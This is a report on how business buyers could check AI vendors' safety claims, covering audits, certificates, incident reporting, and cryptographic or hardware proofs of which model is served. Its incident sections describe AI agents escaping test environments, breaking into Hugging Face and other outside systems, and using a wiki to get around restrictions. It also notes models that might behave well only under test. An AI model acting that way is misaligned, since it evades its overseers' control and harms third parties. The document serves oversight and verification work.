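Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at the same time. These firms were more truthful and reported more pollution at plants where the new rules kept the plant from choosing or paying its auditor. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest people signing up for the new system.

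The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, plants under it polluted less than plants under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

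The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their power supply in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants that exceeded the limit but stayed below one and a half times it. Better audits reduced pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

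The trial could not separate the effects of its four changes. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. For instance, if plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when somebody rechecks the work. They also warn that the engineers doing the backchecks might collude with the auditors over a longer period.

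### Which auditors find more

Short and colleagues had no backchecks, but they had many more audits, 16,795 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory to see which auditors reported more violations. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
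| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Most-trained member has taken nine courses instead of two | About one more |

Experience also helped, though each extra year added less, and graduate degrees made no clear difference. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that women on the factory floor speak more openly to female auditors. Unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An unannounced visit may not help much if the factory always keeps two sets of timecards.

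These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. The researchers did not assign auditors at random, and nobody repeated the inspections, so a team that reported more violations may have been better at finding them or merely stricter about what it counted.

The 8% effect of who pays for the audit looks small beside the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat. One likely reason is that a single firm did every audit in the data, and the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so the data would not capture factories that shopped around for a more lenient firm. Changing who pays may therefore achieve little if the factory can still choose the auditor.

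The fifty companies could copy Gujarat's central fund and random assignment if AI vendors agreed to admit auditors they had not picked. The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy because it needs a second measurement to compare with the first. An engineer can take another reading at the same chimney ten days later, but if two auditors ask the same workers whether they feel free to join a union and get different answers, no reading shows which auditor deserves the bonus.

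## Safety documents, certificates and incident reports from AI vendors

A vendor can answer any of the first four AI conditions, on safety frameworks, certificates, model weights and incident reports, with a document.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, already makes some of this paperwork compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design and disclose their own risk management practices, which government bodies then verify. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A coalition could refuse to buy from vendors that don't comply, on top of any legal penalty, and could ask for the same disclosures from vendors the law doesn't cover.

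### Safety frameworks that vendors write and rewrite

Most safety frameworks use capability thresholds. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. By December 2025, twenty companies had agreed to publish a framework and twelve had done so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, compares the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

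| Content | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Measures to protect model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Anyone can check what a framework contains by reading it. For example, if the coalition required every framework to name the conditions for halting development, four of the twelve would fail.

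Some of the wording in vendors' safety documents is too loose for an arbitrator to enforce. xAI's framework outlines procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could use none of them and still comply. OpenAI promised to hold back any model above its "High" threshold until the risks were "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

Even if safety documents were better worded, most evidence that a vendor keeps its promises would still be inside the company. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI disclosed the lack of monitoring after the break-in, so a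 customer who had read its whole safety framework in June could not have known about it.

The vendor can also change the framework. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists version 3.2 of its framework as effective on 29 April 2026, version 3.3 on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. It publishes a marked-up copy with each version, so buyers can see every change. But a bank that signed a contract in early May would have seen the text change twice by mid-July.

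OpenAI announced its own rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability. Buyers have reason to be suspicious when a company rewrites its rules just as a model approaches the limit, but at least part of this change made the rules stricter. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused some training and required new monitoring, which takes roughly 20% extra computing, for its most capable training runs.

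A contract could name the version in force on the day of signing, but that version may become outdated. OpenAI said its old framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. A contract that froze the old text would have held OpenAI to it anyway, much as Hart's power plant was bound by a coal contract that did not mention ash. A better contract would probably let the vendor make changes, require notice of each one, and let members leave if the vendor drops a promise they relied on.

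Some vendors also publish dated goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of a goal from February 2026. Anthropic wanted to have, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. On 19 October 2026, the company reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October. A reader can check the reported result against the original goal, but Anthropic set the goal, compared its method with the outsiders' work and judged the outcome.

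### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how much an outsider can establish from published documents alone. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights. The researchers turned the text of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only where the documents showed that the company had done what it promised.

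The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Their next lowest average was 34%, for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. That low score is surprising because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

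A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Some of the eleven companies may therefore protect their weights well, but their customers can't tell which ones do.

High scores can mislead as well. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and sound so people can recognise them, but half of the sixteen made no such models and got their points because they had nothing to mark. All sixteen got a point for taking part in a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Only seven got the point for taking part in a forum that shares information about risks. The workers' committees at the Indian factories in the previous section are a similar case.

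Two of the researchers scored every company separately before comparing answers, and they disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, almost a quarter. They attribute much of this to vague wording in the commitments. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for its partnerships with child-protection groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A coalition and a vendor with a contract at stake will probably disagree more often than two researchers with nothing to gain.

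### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or SOC 2 report covers

Condition 2 has an advantage over published documents because an auditor looks inside the organisation. The main certificate for AI follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI. The standard covers, for example, who is responsible for what and how the organisation identifies and treats risks. According to DQS, a company that sells these audits, a certifier examines the management system in two stages, issues a certificate if the system conforms, and then returns periodically.

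ISO QSL (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a standard for AI tools and doesn't tell a company how to build a model. A vendor can therefore follow its procedures, release a model that gives dangerous answers, and keep its certificate.

The vendor also chooses how much of its business to certify. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. Suppose a vendor with 3,000 employees certifies only the 40-person department that runs its customer-support chatbot. It can truthfully advertise the certificate, even though the auditors never met the people who train and test its models. The coalition can prevent this fairly easily by requiring the certificate to cover the development, testing and release of the models its members buy.

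Audits also vary in rigour. Aguardic, an AI vendor, notes in its guide to the standard that a company can comply through policies and procedures that staff follow, without automatic controls to enforce them. Only some auditors ask for stronger technical evidence. A vendor that wants an easy audit can therefore look for a lenient auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did when they could choose their own.

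Another standard, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets requirements meant to make certifiers competent, consistent and impartial. These should help, but they have to apply to whoever does the inspecting. The Karachi factory's certificate also came from a scheme with accredited certifiers, but a subcontractor carried out the audit.

Business customers of cloud software often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. This is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls that a service company uses to keep its systems and its customers' data secure. The vendor defines the system under review and can add other subjects, such as privacy or availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. A buyer can learn more from a full Type 2 report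 than from a bare certificate, but still little about how a model behaves.

An accurate report can also leave out the riskiest part of the business. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached the internet during security tests and entered other organisations' systems. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A SOC 2 report limited to the systems that hold customer data would not have covered that infrastructure.

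Condition 2 comes closest of the four to passing all five steps, largely because it sets few requirements for the model. There is a written standard, the auditor has access, the buyer can see the certificate, and a vendor that stops complying can lose it.

### Penetration tests and security audits of model weights

Condition 3 is hard for customers to check. They may never notice a theft of the vendor's weights, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place and the service unchanged.

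In a penetration test, the vendor hires specialists to try to break into its systems under agreed rules. If they copy the weights, or a dummy file stored in the same place, the vendor has failed. If they don't, the coalition learns only that this team could not copy the file by the permitted routes in the time it had. A foreign intelligence service could spend a year on the same target and could bribe an employee, a method few companies would let a tester use.

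A security audit examines the controls directly. Suppose a vendor states that 20 people can copy its weights. An auditor who checks the access list might find 65 accounts, 12 of which belong to former employees. The auditor can also check whether the system logs every copy and whether anyone reads the logs. These are clear findings that an arbitrator could use. Threats from a vendor's own staff deserve particular attention because, of the sixteen companies in the White House study, only Anthropic disclosed a programme for dealing with them.

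Both methods work best on familiar weaknesses. The escapes of 2026 illustrate this, although they involved test environments and not stores of weights. At Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected machines to the internet when staff believed they were cut off. An auditor could have found this by trying to open an outside website. At OpenAI, the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software (OpenAI, 2026). An auditor checking only for known flaws would have missed it.

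Buyers can't just ask to read the results of a vendor's security assessment, because those results list weaknesses a thief could use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that complete openness about how model weights are protected could undermine that protection. The coalition therefore needs an assessor to read the full results and tell members which standard the vendor met, when, and for which systems.

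A buyer also has to put the weight-security condition to the right company. A software firm that sends its customers' questions to another company's model has no weights to protect. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about the White House commitments, which included weight security even for companies that largely do not develop models. If the supermarket chain buys an AI tool from such a firm, the condition has to apply to the developer of the underlying model.

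### Questionnaires and the people who read them

Buyers often collect a vendor's answers through a questionnaire. American universities share one called the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which asks about security and privacy. A vendor can fill it in once and give the same answers to many universities. If the fifty companies each sent their own 200-question form, every vendor would have to give 10,000 answers. A shared form would require only 200, and would make it harder for a vendor to give the bank and the hospital group different answers.

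Public agencies in the United States have begun to pool information on AI. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes how members of the GovAI Coalition collect transparency data from cooperating vendors and draft contract templates for others to reuse. Royall led a San Antonio team that ran nearly 30 trials of new technology over seven years and found, when it added responsible-AI requirements to the city's purchases, that one city did not have enough leverage to make them work.

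The trials also exposed problems that a questionnaire could easily miss. Some classification systems trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets. A vendor could have reported its accuracy honestly and still misled the city. Buyers can't run such a trial for credence attributes. If a vendor answers "yes" when asked whether it restricts access to its weights, that could mean that five people have access or that five hundred do.

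The coalition could test whether vendors' answers are worth collecting by keeping dated copies and later comparing them with the incidents that came to light. This could show which questions, if any, careful vendors had answered differently from careless ones. It would take years, because there are few vendors and incidents are rare.

Buyers also need someone who can understand vendors' answers. In March 2026 the British trade association techUK held a half-day workshop with vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. Its *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) reports that buyers rarely ask for model cards (developers' descriptions of a model's abilities, tests and limits), mainly because most procurement professionals don't know how to interpret them. Participants also found vendors' disclosures largely inadequate, and said buyers had too little leverage or technical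 knowledge to demand better ones.

A half-day workshop is weaker evidence than a survey, and people who attend a workshop on AI procurement may be unusually worried about the subject. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reaches a similar conclusion about the British military, which has more resources than most buyers. It argues that the military cannot meaningfully apply its own assurance requirements when buying AI unless it has technically capable buyers. A coalition of fifty companies could share a few specialists to read model cards, audit scopes and framework changes for all of them.

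Buyers who read a vendor's documents carefully can still miss AI that is added after the purchase. techUK reports that suppliers regularly switch on AI features in products that customers already have, sometimes without telling them. A questionnaire from the original sale would not cover these features, so the contract has to require a new one whenever a supplier adds AI.

### Incident reports and the date of discovery

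Condition 4 gives vendors a deadline for reporting serious incidents, such as the fifteen days in the earlier example. The events of 2026 show how this would work in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could break into computer systems. In both companies' tests, agents escaped the test environment and entered the systems of real organisations.

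The dates below come from AI Incident Database (2026), The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and the two companies.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Company's public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | About 11 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
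| Anthropic model enters another outside system | January | August | 9 September |

If the fifteen days begin when the company discovers an incident, Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents nine days before the deadline. If they begin when the incident occurs, it disclosed the earliest one months late. It published its account of the January incident between 9 and 39 days after discovery, depending on when in August it found the incident. Buyers can easily check when a vendor published a report, but the deadline depends on the date of discovery, which is in the vendor's own records.

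Sometimes the victim reveals an incident first. Hugging Face published an account of its break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Anthropic disclosed incidents affecting three organisations in July, and the two it had reached by then had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had kept quiet, buyers might never have heard about those incidents.

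It is much harder to know whether a vendor has reported everything. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the January incident. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did, and found no cases beyond the four. As The Next Web observes, reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and finding out can be very expensive. A vendor that never searches can truthfully report no incidents, and a coalition that ranks vendors by their number of incidents would place it above Anthropic.

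The condition could reduce this problem by requiring vendors to search for incidents regularly and to report what they searched along with what they found. A report of no incidents is more informative when it includes the scope of the search, such as 481 million transcripts.

OpenAI also added to its account over time. The Record noted that the first version did not specify which data the models had reached or how long they had been inside. A week later OpenAI added that its models had also entered a small number of accounts on other services. In September outside researchers reported about 18,000 messages that AI agents had posted on a little-known German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. Early reports of security breaches are often incomplete, so later additions don't prove bad faith. But this means a vendor can meet a fifteen-day deadline with a report that leaves out much of what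 happened.

It is also unclear what counts as an incident. In the wiki case, the agents used the site to share answers and get around restrictions, which doesn't look much like a traditional break-in. Muncaster quotes OpenAI's admission that developers "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the Hugging Face case mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A contract would be safer if it listed reportable events, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, regardless of the cause or whether anyone was harmed.

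### Statements that evidence can contradict

The best argument for asking vendors for documents is that a specific statement can later turn out to be false. If a vendor in Anthropic's position had written on 1 July 2026, "Since 1 January, no model of ours has entered an outside system without permission," the January incident would have made that statement false, even if the vendor believed it at the time. Nothing that emerged later that summer would have clearly contradicted a vaguer statement such as "We take the security of our tests seriously."

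A specific statement can also change what happens inside the company. The person who signs it has a reason to ask for a search first, particularly if a false statement brings legal penalties. Employees can also compare the statement with what they see at work. Anthropic has a policy for staff who want to report breaches of its safety framework, but they can report a breach only if the framework is specific enough for the company to breach it.

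Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The fifty companies could apply this to their first four conditions by asking vendors for more specific statements.

| Condition | Vague statement | Statement that evidence could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | "We follow our safety framework." | "Before releasing this model, we ran every test listed in the framework dated 8 July." |
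| Certificate | "We have ISO/IEC 42001 certification." | "Our certificate covers the teams that train, test and release the model you are buying." |
| Weight security | "We protect our weights to a high standard." | "On 1 July, 20 people could copy the weights, and our systems logged every copy." |
| Incident reports | "We report serious incidents promptly." | "We searched all test records since 1 January and found no unauthorised access to outside systems." |

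A buyer can check the certificate statement against the scope printed on the certificate. Someone needs access to the vendor's records to check any of the other statements before something goes wrong.

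## Checking the model a buyer is actually served

Condition 5 requires the vendor to serve the model that testers examined and to give notice of changes. Buyers can check part of this themselves, because they can test the service they pay for as often as they like.

### What buyers can measure on their own tasks

The bank could collect 400 real customer questions, have its staff write the correct answers, and count the model's errors. The hospital group could count how often the model refuses a legitimate question about a drug dose. Either could repeat its test monthly to see whether the results change.

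Suppose the bank finds 20 wrong answers out of 400, an error rate of 5%. A different set of 400 questions would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 2.9% to 7.1%. The bank can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 10%, but not that it is below 7%.

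A month later the bank tests 400 new questions and finds 28 wrong answers, or 7%. The model may have become worse, but the difference between two samples of this size has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the two-point rise could be due to chance. With 4,000 questions a month, the margin would be about one point, and the same rise would be good evidence of a change. Fifty companies could reach 4,000 by contributing 80 questions each.

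A good score on these questions is weak evidence about rare or hidden behaviour. The bank's customers don't ask for help with building a weapon, so its test can't show how the model would respond to someone who did. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only a 4% chance of turning up among 4,000 questions. A model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test could also score well. The coalition needs specialist testers for these risks, and their findings are useful to a buyer only if the buyer gets the model they tested.

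### How the served model can differ from the tested one

Customers usually reach a model through an API, a connection that sends their prompt to the provider's computers and returns the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could advertise one model and run another, such as a smaller model, a retrained version or a compressed copy.

Compression, which engineers call quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 200 at four bits, so the provider needs fewer chips to run it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money, such as skipping some of the model's layers, ignoring the early part of a long conversation, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question.

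A provider may substitute a model without committing fraud, for example by rerouting requests at busy times or releasing an update that it considers an improvement. But Cai and colleagues warn that even subtle changes from compression or retraining might affect a model's safety. If testers examined a 16-bit version in June, their results may not hold for a 4-bit copy or a September update.

### Version labels and notice

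The cheapest protection is a contract that names the exact version of the model, including its level of compression, and requires notice before any change so that testers have time to repeat their work. Naming the exact version also gives the buyer something to enforce, because a precise label, like the specific statements in the previous section, can turn out to be false.

But the label comes from the vendor. A digital signature on each answer doesn't help much because, as Song points out, the signer is the party whose cheating the buyer wants to detect. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. When Cai and colleagues asked several models about themselves, they typically gave only their family name and developer. Questions about size or compression got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction telling a model it was Meta's LLaMA often made it give that name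 instead of its own.

### Comparing the answers

Buyers can also compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, but simple comparisons miss compressed copies. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge exam and its compressed 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Programs trained to tell the two versions' writing apart did no better than chance.

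Newer methods look at the probability of each answer. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the advertised model on the auditor's own computer and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less improbable, so the method adjusts for a shift across the whole batch before counting the answers that remain very improbable. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services.

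The table gives the chance of detecting a service that advertises Qwen3.8-27B, uses the model's normal settings, and secretly sends some of 200 requests to another model.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
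| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row matters most for condition 5. The method almost never detected the previous release when it came from the developer's own platform, and doubling the audit to 400 requests did not help at the 10% rate. A developer that moved some customers back to an older version without telling them could pass this test.

Compressed copies can also give detectably different answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a case in which a provider claimed to run a small model at 16 bits but sent 10% of requests to a 4-bit copy. With a well-chosen question, about 72 queries were enough for a 95% chance of at least one telltale answer. With a poorly chosen question, telltale answers appeared about as often as false alarms.

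*API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, which the developers of most leading models keep private. For these closed models, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's own. The test repeatedly asks both services to pick a random number, letter or colour. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and this pattern helps identify it. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and detection rates were high across 16 models when the reseller had replaced the model completely. However, some harmless changes of settings also caused false alarms, and a reseller that recognises the questions can evade detection by sending them to the real model.

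These comparisons can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer, because the trusted reference for a closed model is the developer's official API. If the developer substitutes another model there, the reference changes too. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests which software tools a model chooses, also treats the official API as trusted.

The coalition could partly avoid this problem by having testers record a fingerprint on the day they examine the model. Members could then compare the service with that record each month. A mismatch would show that the model or a setting had changed, but not which. An arbitrator would probably need the vendor's records to tell, so a mismatch is better used as grounds for demanding those records than as proof of a breach.

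### Hardware attestation

A chip can provide evidence about which software it is running. In hardware attestation, a protected area of the processor measures the software loaded into it and signs a certificate with a key built into the chip. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that a customer can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and an auditor can compare it with the fingerprints of published code. If the measurement also covers the weights, the bank's software could send prompts only if the weights match the ones that testers examined.

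Protection slows the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight model on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Protection reduced the number of words produced per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one request at a time. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher estimate of about 20% for the same type of chip.

Compatibility is a bigger obstacle, because this kind of attestation works only on certain Nvidia chips. Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a vendor that relies on those would need different hardware. Buyers also have to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's defenses against attackers who try to extract secrets while it is running.

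Several smaller providers already sell attested services, and Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing "private inference", which builds on the same technology. The early record is mixed. After a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them, OpenRouter, which forwards prompts to many providers, disconnected three providers, one of which apparently runs only attested hardware. That case involved leaked prompts, not substituted models, but it suggests that certifying the protected machine does not secure the whole service around it.

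### How FlashProve proves which weights produced an answer

With cryptographic proof, a buyer does not need to trust the chip maker. The provider proves mathematically that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that producing these proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model.

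In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic and academic collaborators presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype that makes these proofs much faster. FlashProve works in two stages.

First, the provider publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. If the provider later swaps in different weights, they will not match the string, and nobody can recover the weights from the string.

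Second, the provider proves individual answers. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes billions of additions and multiplications. The proving program records these steps, encodes the record so that one false step would change much of the encoding, and commits to the result. It then reveals the numbers at a few positions in the encoding. A formula picks these positions only after the commitment, so the provider can't prepare just those positions. Random masking keeps the revealed numbers from disclosing the weights.

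Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public. The figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the test model | 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Time to make the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
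| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, or 17 for a single request |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| GPU time, compared with running the model normally | About 70 to 95 times as much |

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only previous proof for this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's batch speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

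FlashProve still can't cover most commercial use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words, which is too short for a long contract or a patient's full record. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) also points out that, by default, each proof checks only whether the next token is the one the model considered most likely. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Commercial services often pick at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. If a vendor cuts a reply short, the proof still passes because it covers only the shortened reply.

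The model in the proof can also differ from the model in service. Ordinary AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, while a proof needs exact arithmetic. FlashProve therefore uses a version of the model that works in whole numbers. That version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Song objects that an honest provider running the ordinary version may be unable to prove that some of its genuine answers are genuine. The vendor could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, but then testers should examine that version too.

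Buyers must also trust the software. The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match exactly.

### Other proofs, and checking only some answers

Two other systems from November 2026 avoid some of these limits but have different weaknesses. Solberg's Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to leak a closed model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

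Song's FlashProve-Next checks random pieces of the calculation as the vendor ran it and allows for rounding, so it doesn't need a whole-number version. At the default settings, however, a vendor could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Reducing that allowance to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

A coalition could reduce the cost of any of these systems by asking for proofs of only a few answers. If a vendor substitutes the model on 10% of requests and every proof exposes a substitution, proofs of 29 randomly chosen answers have a just over 95% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of catching the vendor. Guo and colleagues show that sampling works even with weak proofs. If each proof exposes a false answer only 1% of the time, checking about 3,000 requests still gives a 95% chance of catching the same vendor.

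Proving a request with FlashProve takes 95 times the normal GPU time, so proving one request in 10,000 would add about 1% to the vendor's total. The vendor must not know in advance which requests it will have to prove, or it could use the right model only for those. Random checks work only against frequent substitution. They would probably miss a vendor that served one customer a different model for an afternoon.

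### Connecting an audit to the product

Proof of inference shows which model produced an answer, but not how good that model is. Suppose testers examine a model in June and ask the vendor to prove some of its test answers against a published commitment. In September, the bank checks proofs of its own answers against the same commitment. If both sets pass, the June findings apply to the model the bank is using. Constantin reports that Anthropic suggests a similar use, in which independent evaluators confirm that they are testing the model in service.

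If the testers found that the model gave dangerous advice in 3% of trials, the bank's proofs would still pass, and would confirm that the bank was buying the model with that fault.

Checking that the weights match also does not cover the software around the model. Many vendors use separate filters to block dangerous requests or answers. If the vendor switched off a filter in August, the September proofs would still pass, even though the testers had examined the model with the filter on. Condition 5 should therefore name the filters and other safeguards used in the test, and require notice when the vendor changes any of them.

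## Independent audits inside AI companies

Buyers' own tests can't show whether a vendor switched off a filter in August or which day its staff discovered an incident, but the vendor's records may. Condition 6 therefore requires vendors to admit an independent auditor who can see non-public evidence. This can make the first five conditions much easier to check, though it doesn't by itself make a model safer.

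Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted independent audits in principle. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), both made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A coalition would mostly have to negotiate the terms, especially what the auditor may see and what it may tell buyers.

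### Comparing promises with records

In 2025, AI governance researchers proposed third-party compliance reviews for safety frameworks. The reviewer would compare what a developer promised in its framework with what its staff did.

For example, a framework might list ten tests and require a named executive to approve the results before any release. The reviewer finds the ten test logs and the approval, and checks that all eleven are dated before the release. If the biology test finished four days after the release, the vendor broke its promise, and an arbitrator could confirm that from the dates. The reviewer should also interview the people who ran the tests, because a log shows that a test took place but may not show whether anyone tried hard to bring out the model's full abilities.

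A compliance review doesn't assess whether the ten tests were the right ones, so a developer with a weak framework can pass easily. A vague framework leaves the reviewer with nothing definite to compare with the records. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators build their work around developers' specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one.

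An auditor can make similar comparisons for the other conditions.

| Condition | What an auditor inside the company can compare | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Promises with test logs, release records and staff accounts | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| 2. Certificate | The certified scope with the teams that build the model | How the model behaves |
| 3. Weight security | The stated access list with the accounts that can copy the weights | Attacks that nobody has anticipated |
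| 4. Incident reports | The reported discovery date with internal messages and logs | Incidents that left no trace |
| 5. Served model | The version and filters that testers examined with those in service | Changes after the auditor's last check |

An auditor is most useful for condition 5 when the model's weights are private and buyers have no trusted copy to compare with the service. The auditor can work from the stored weights and confirm that they match the commitment the vendor published for a proof system such as FlashProve.

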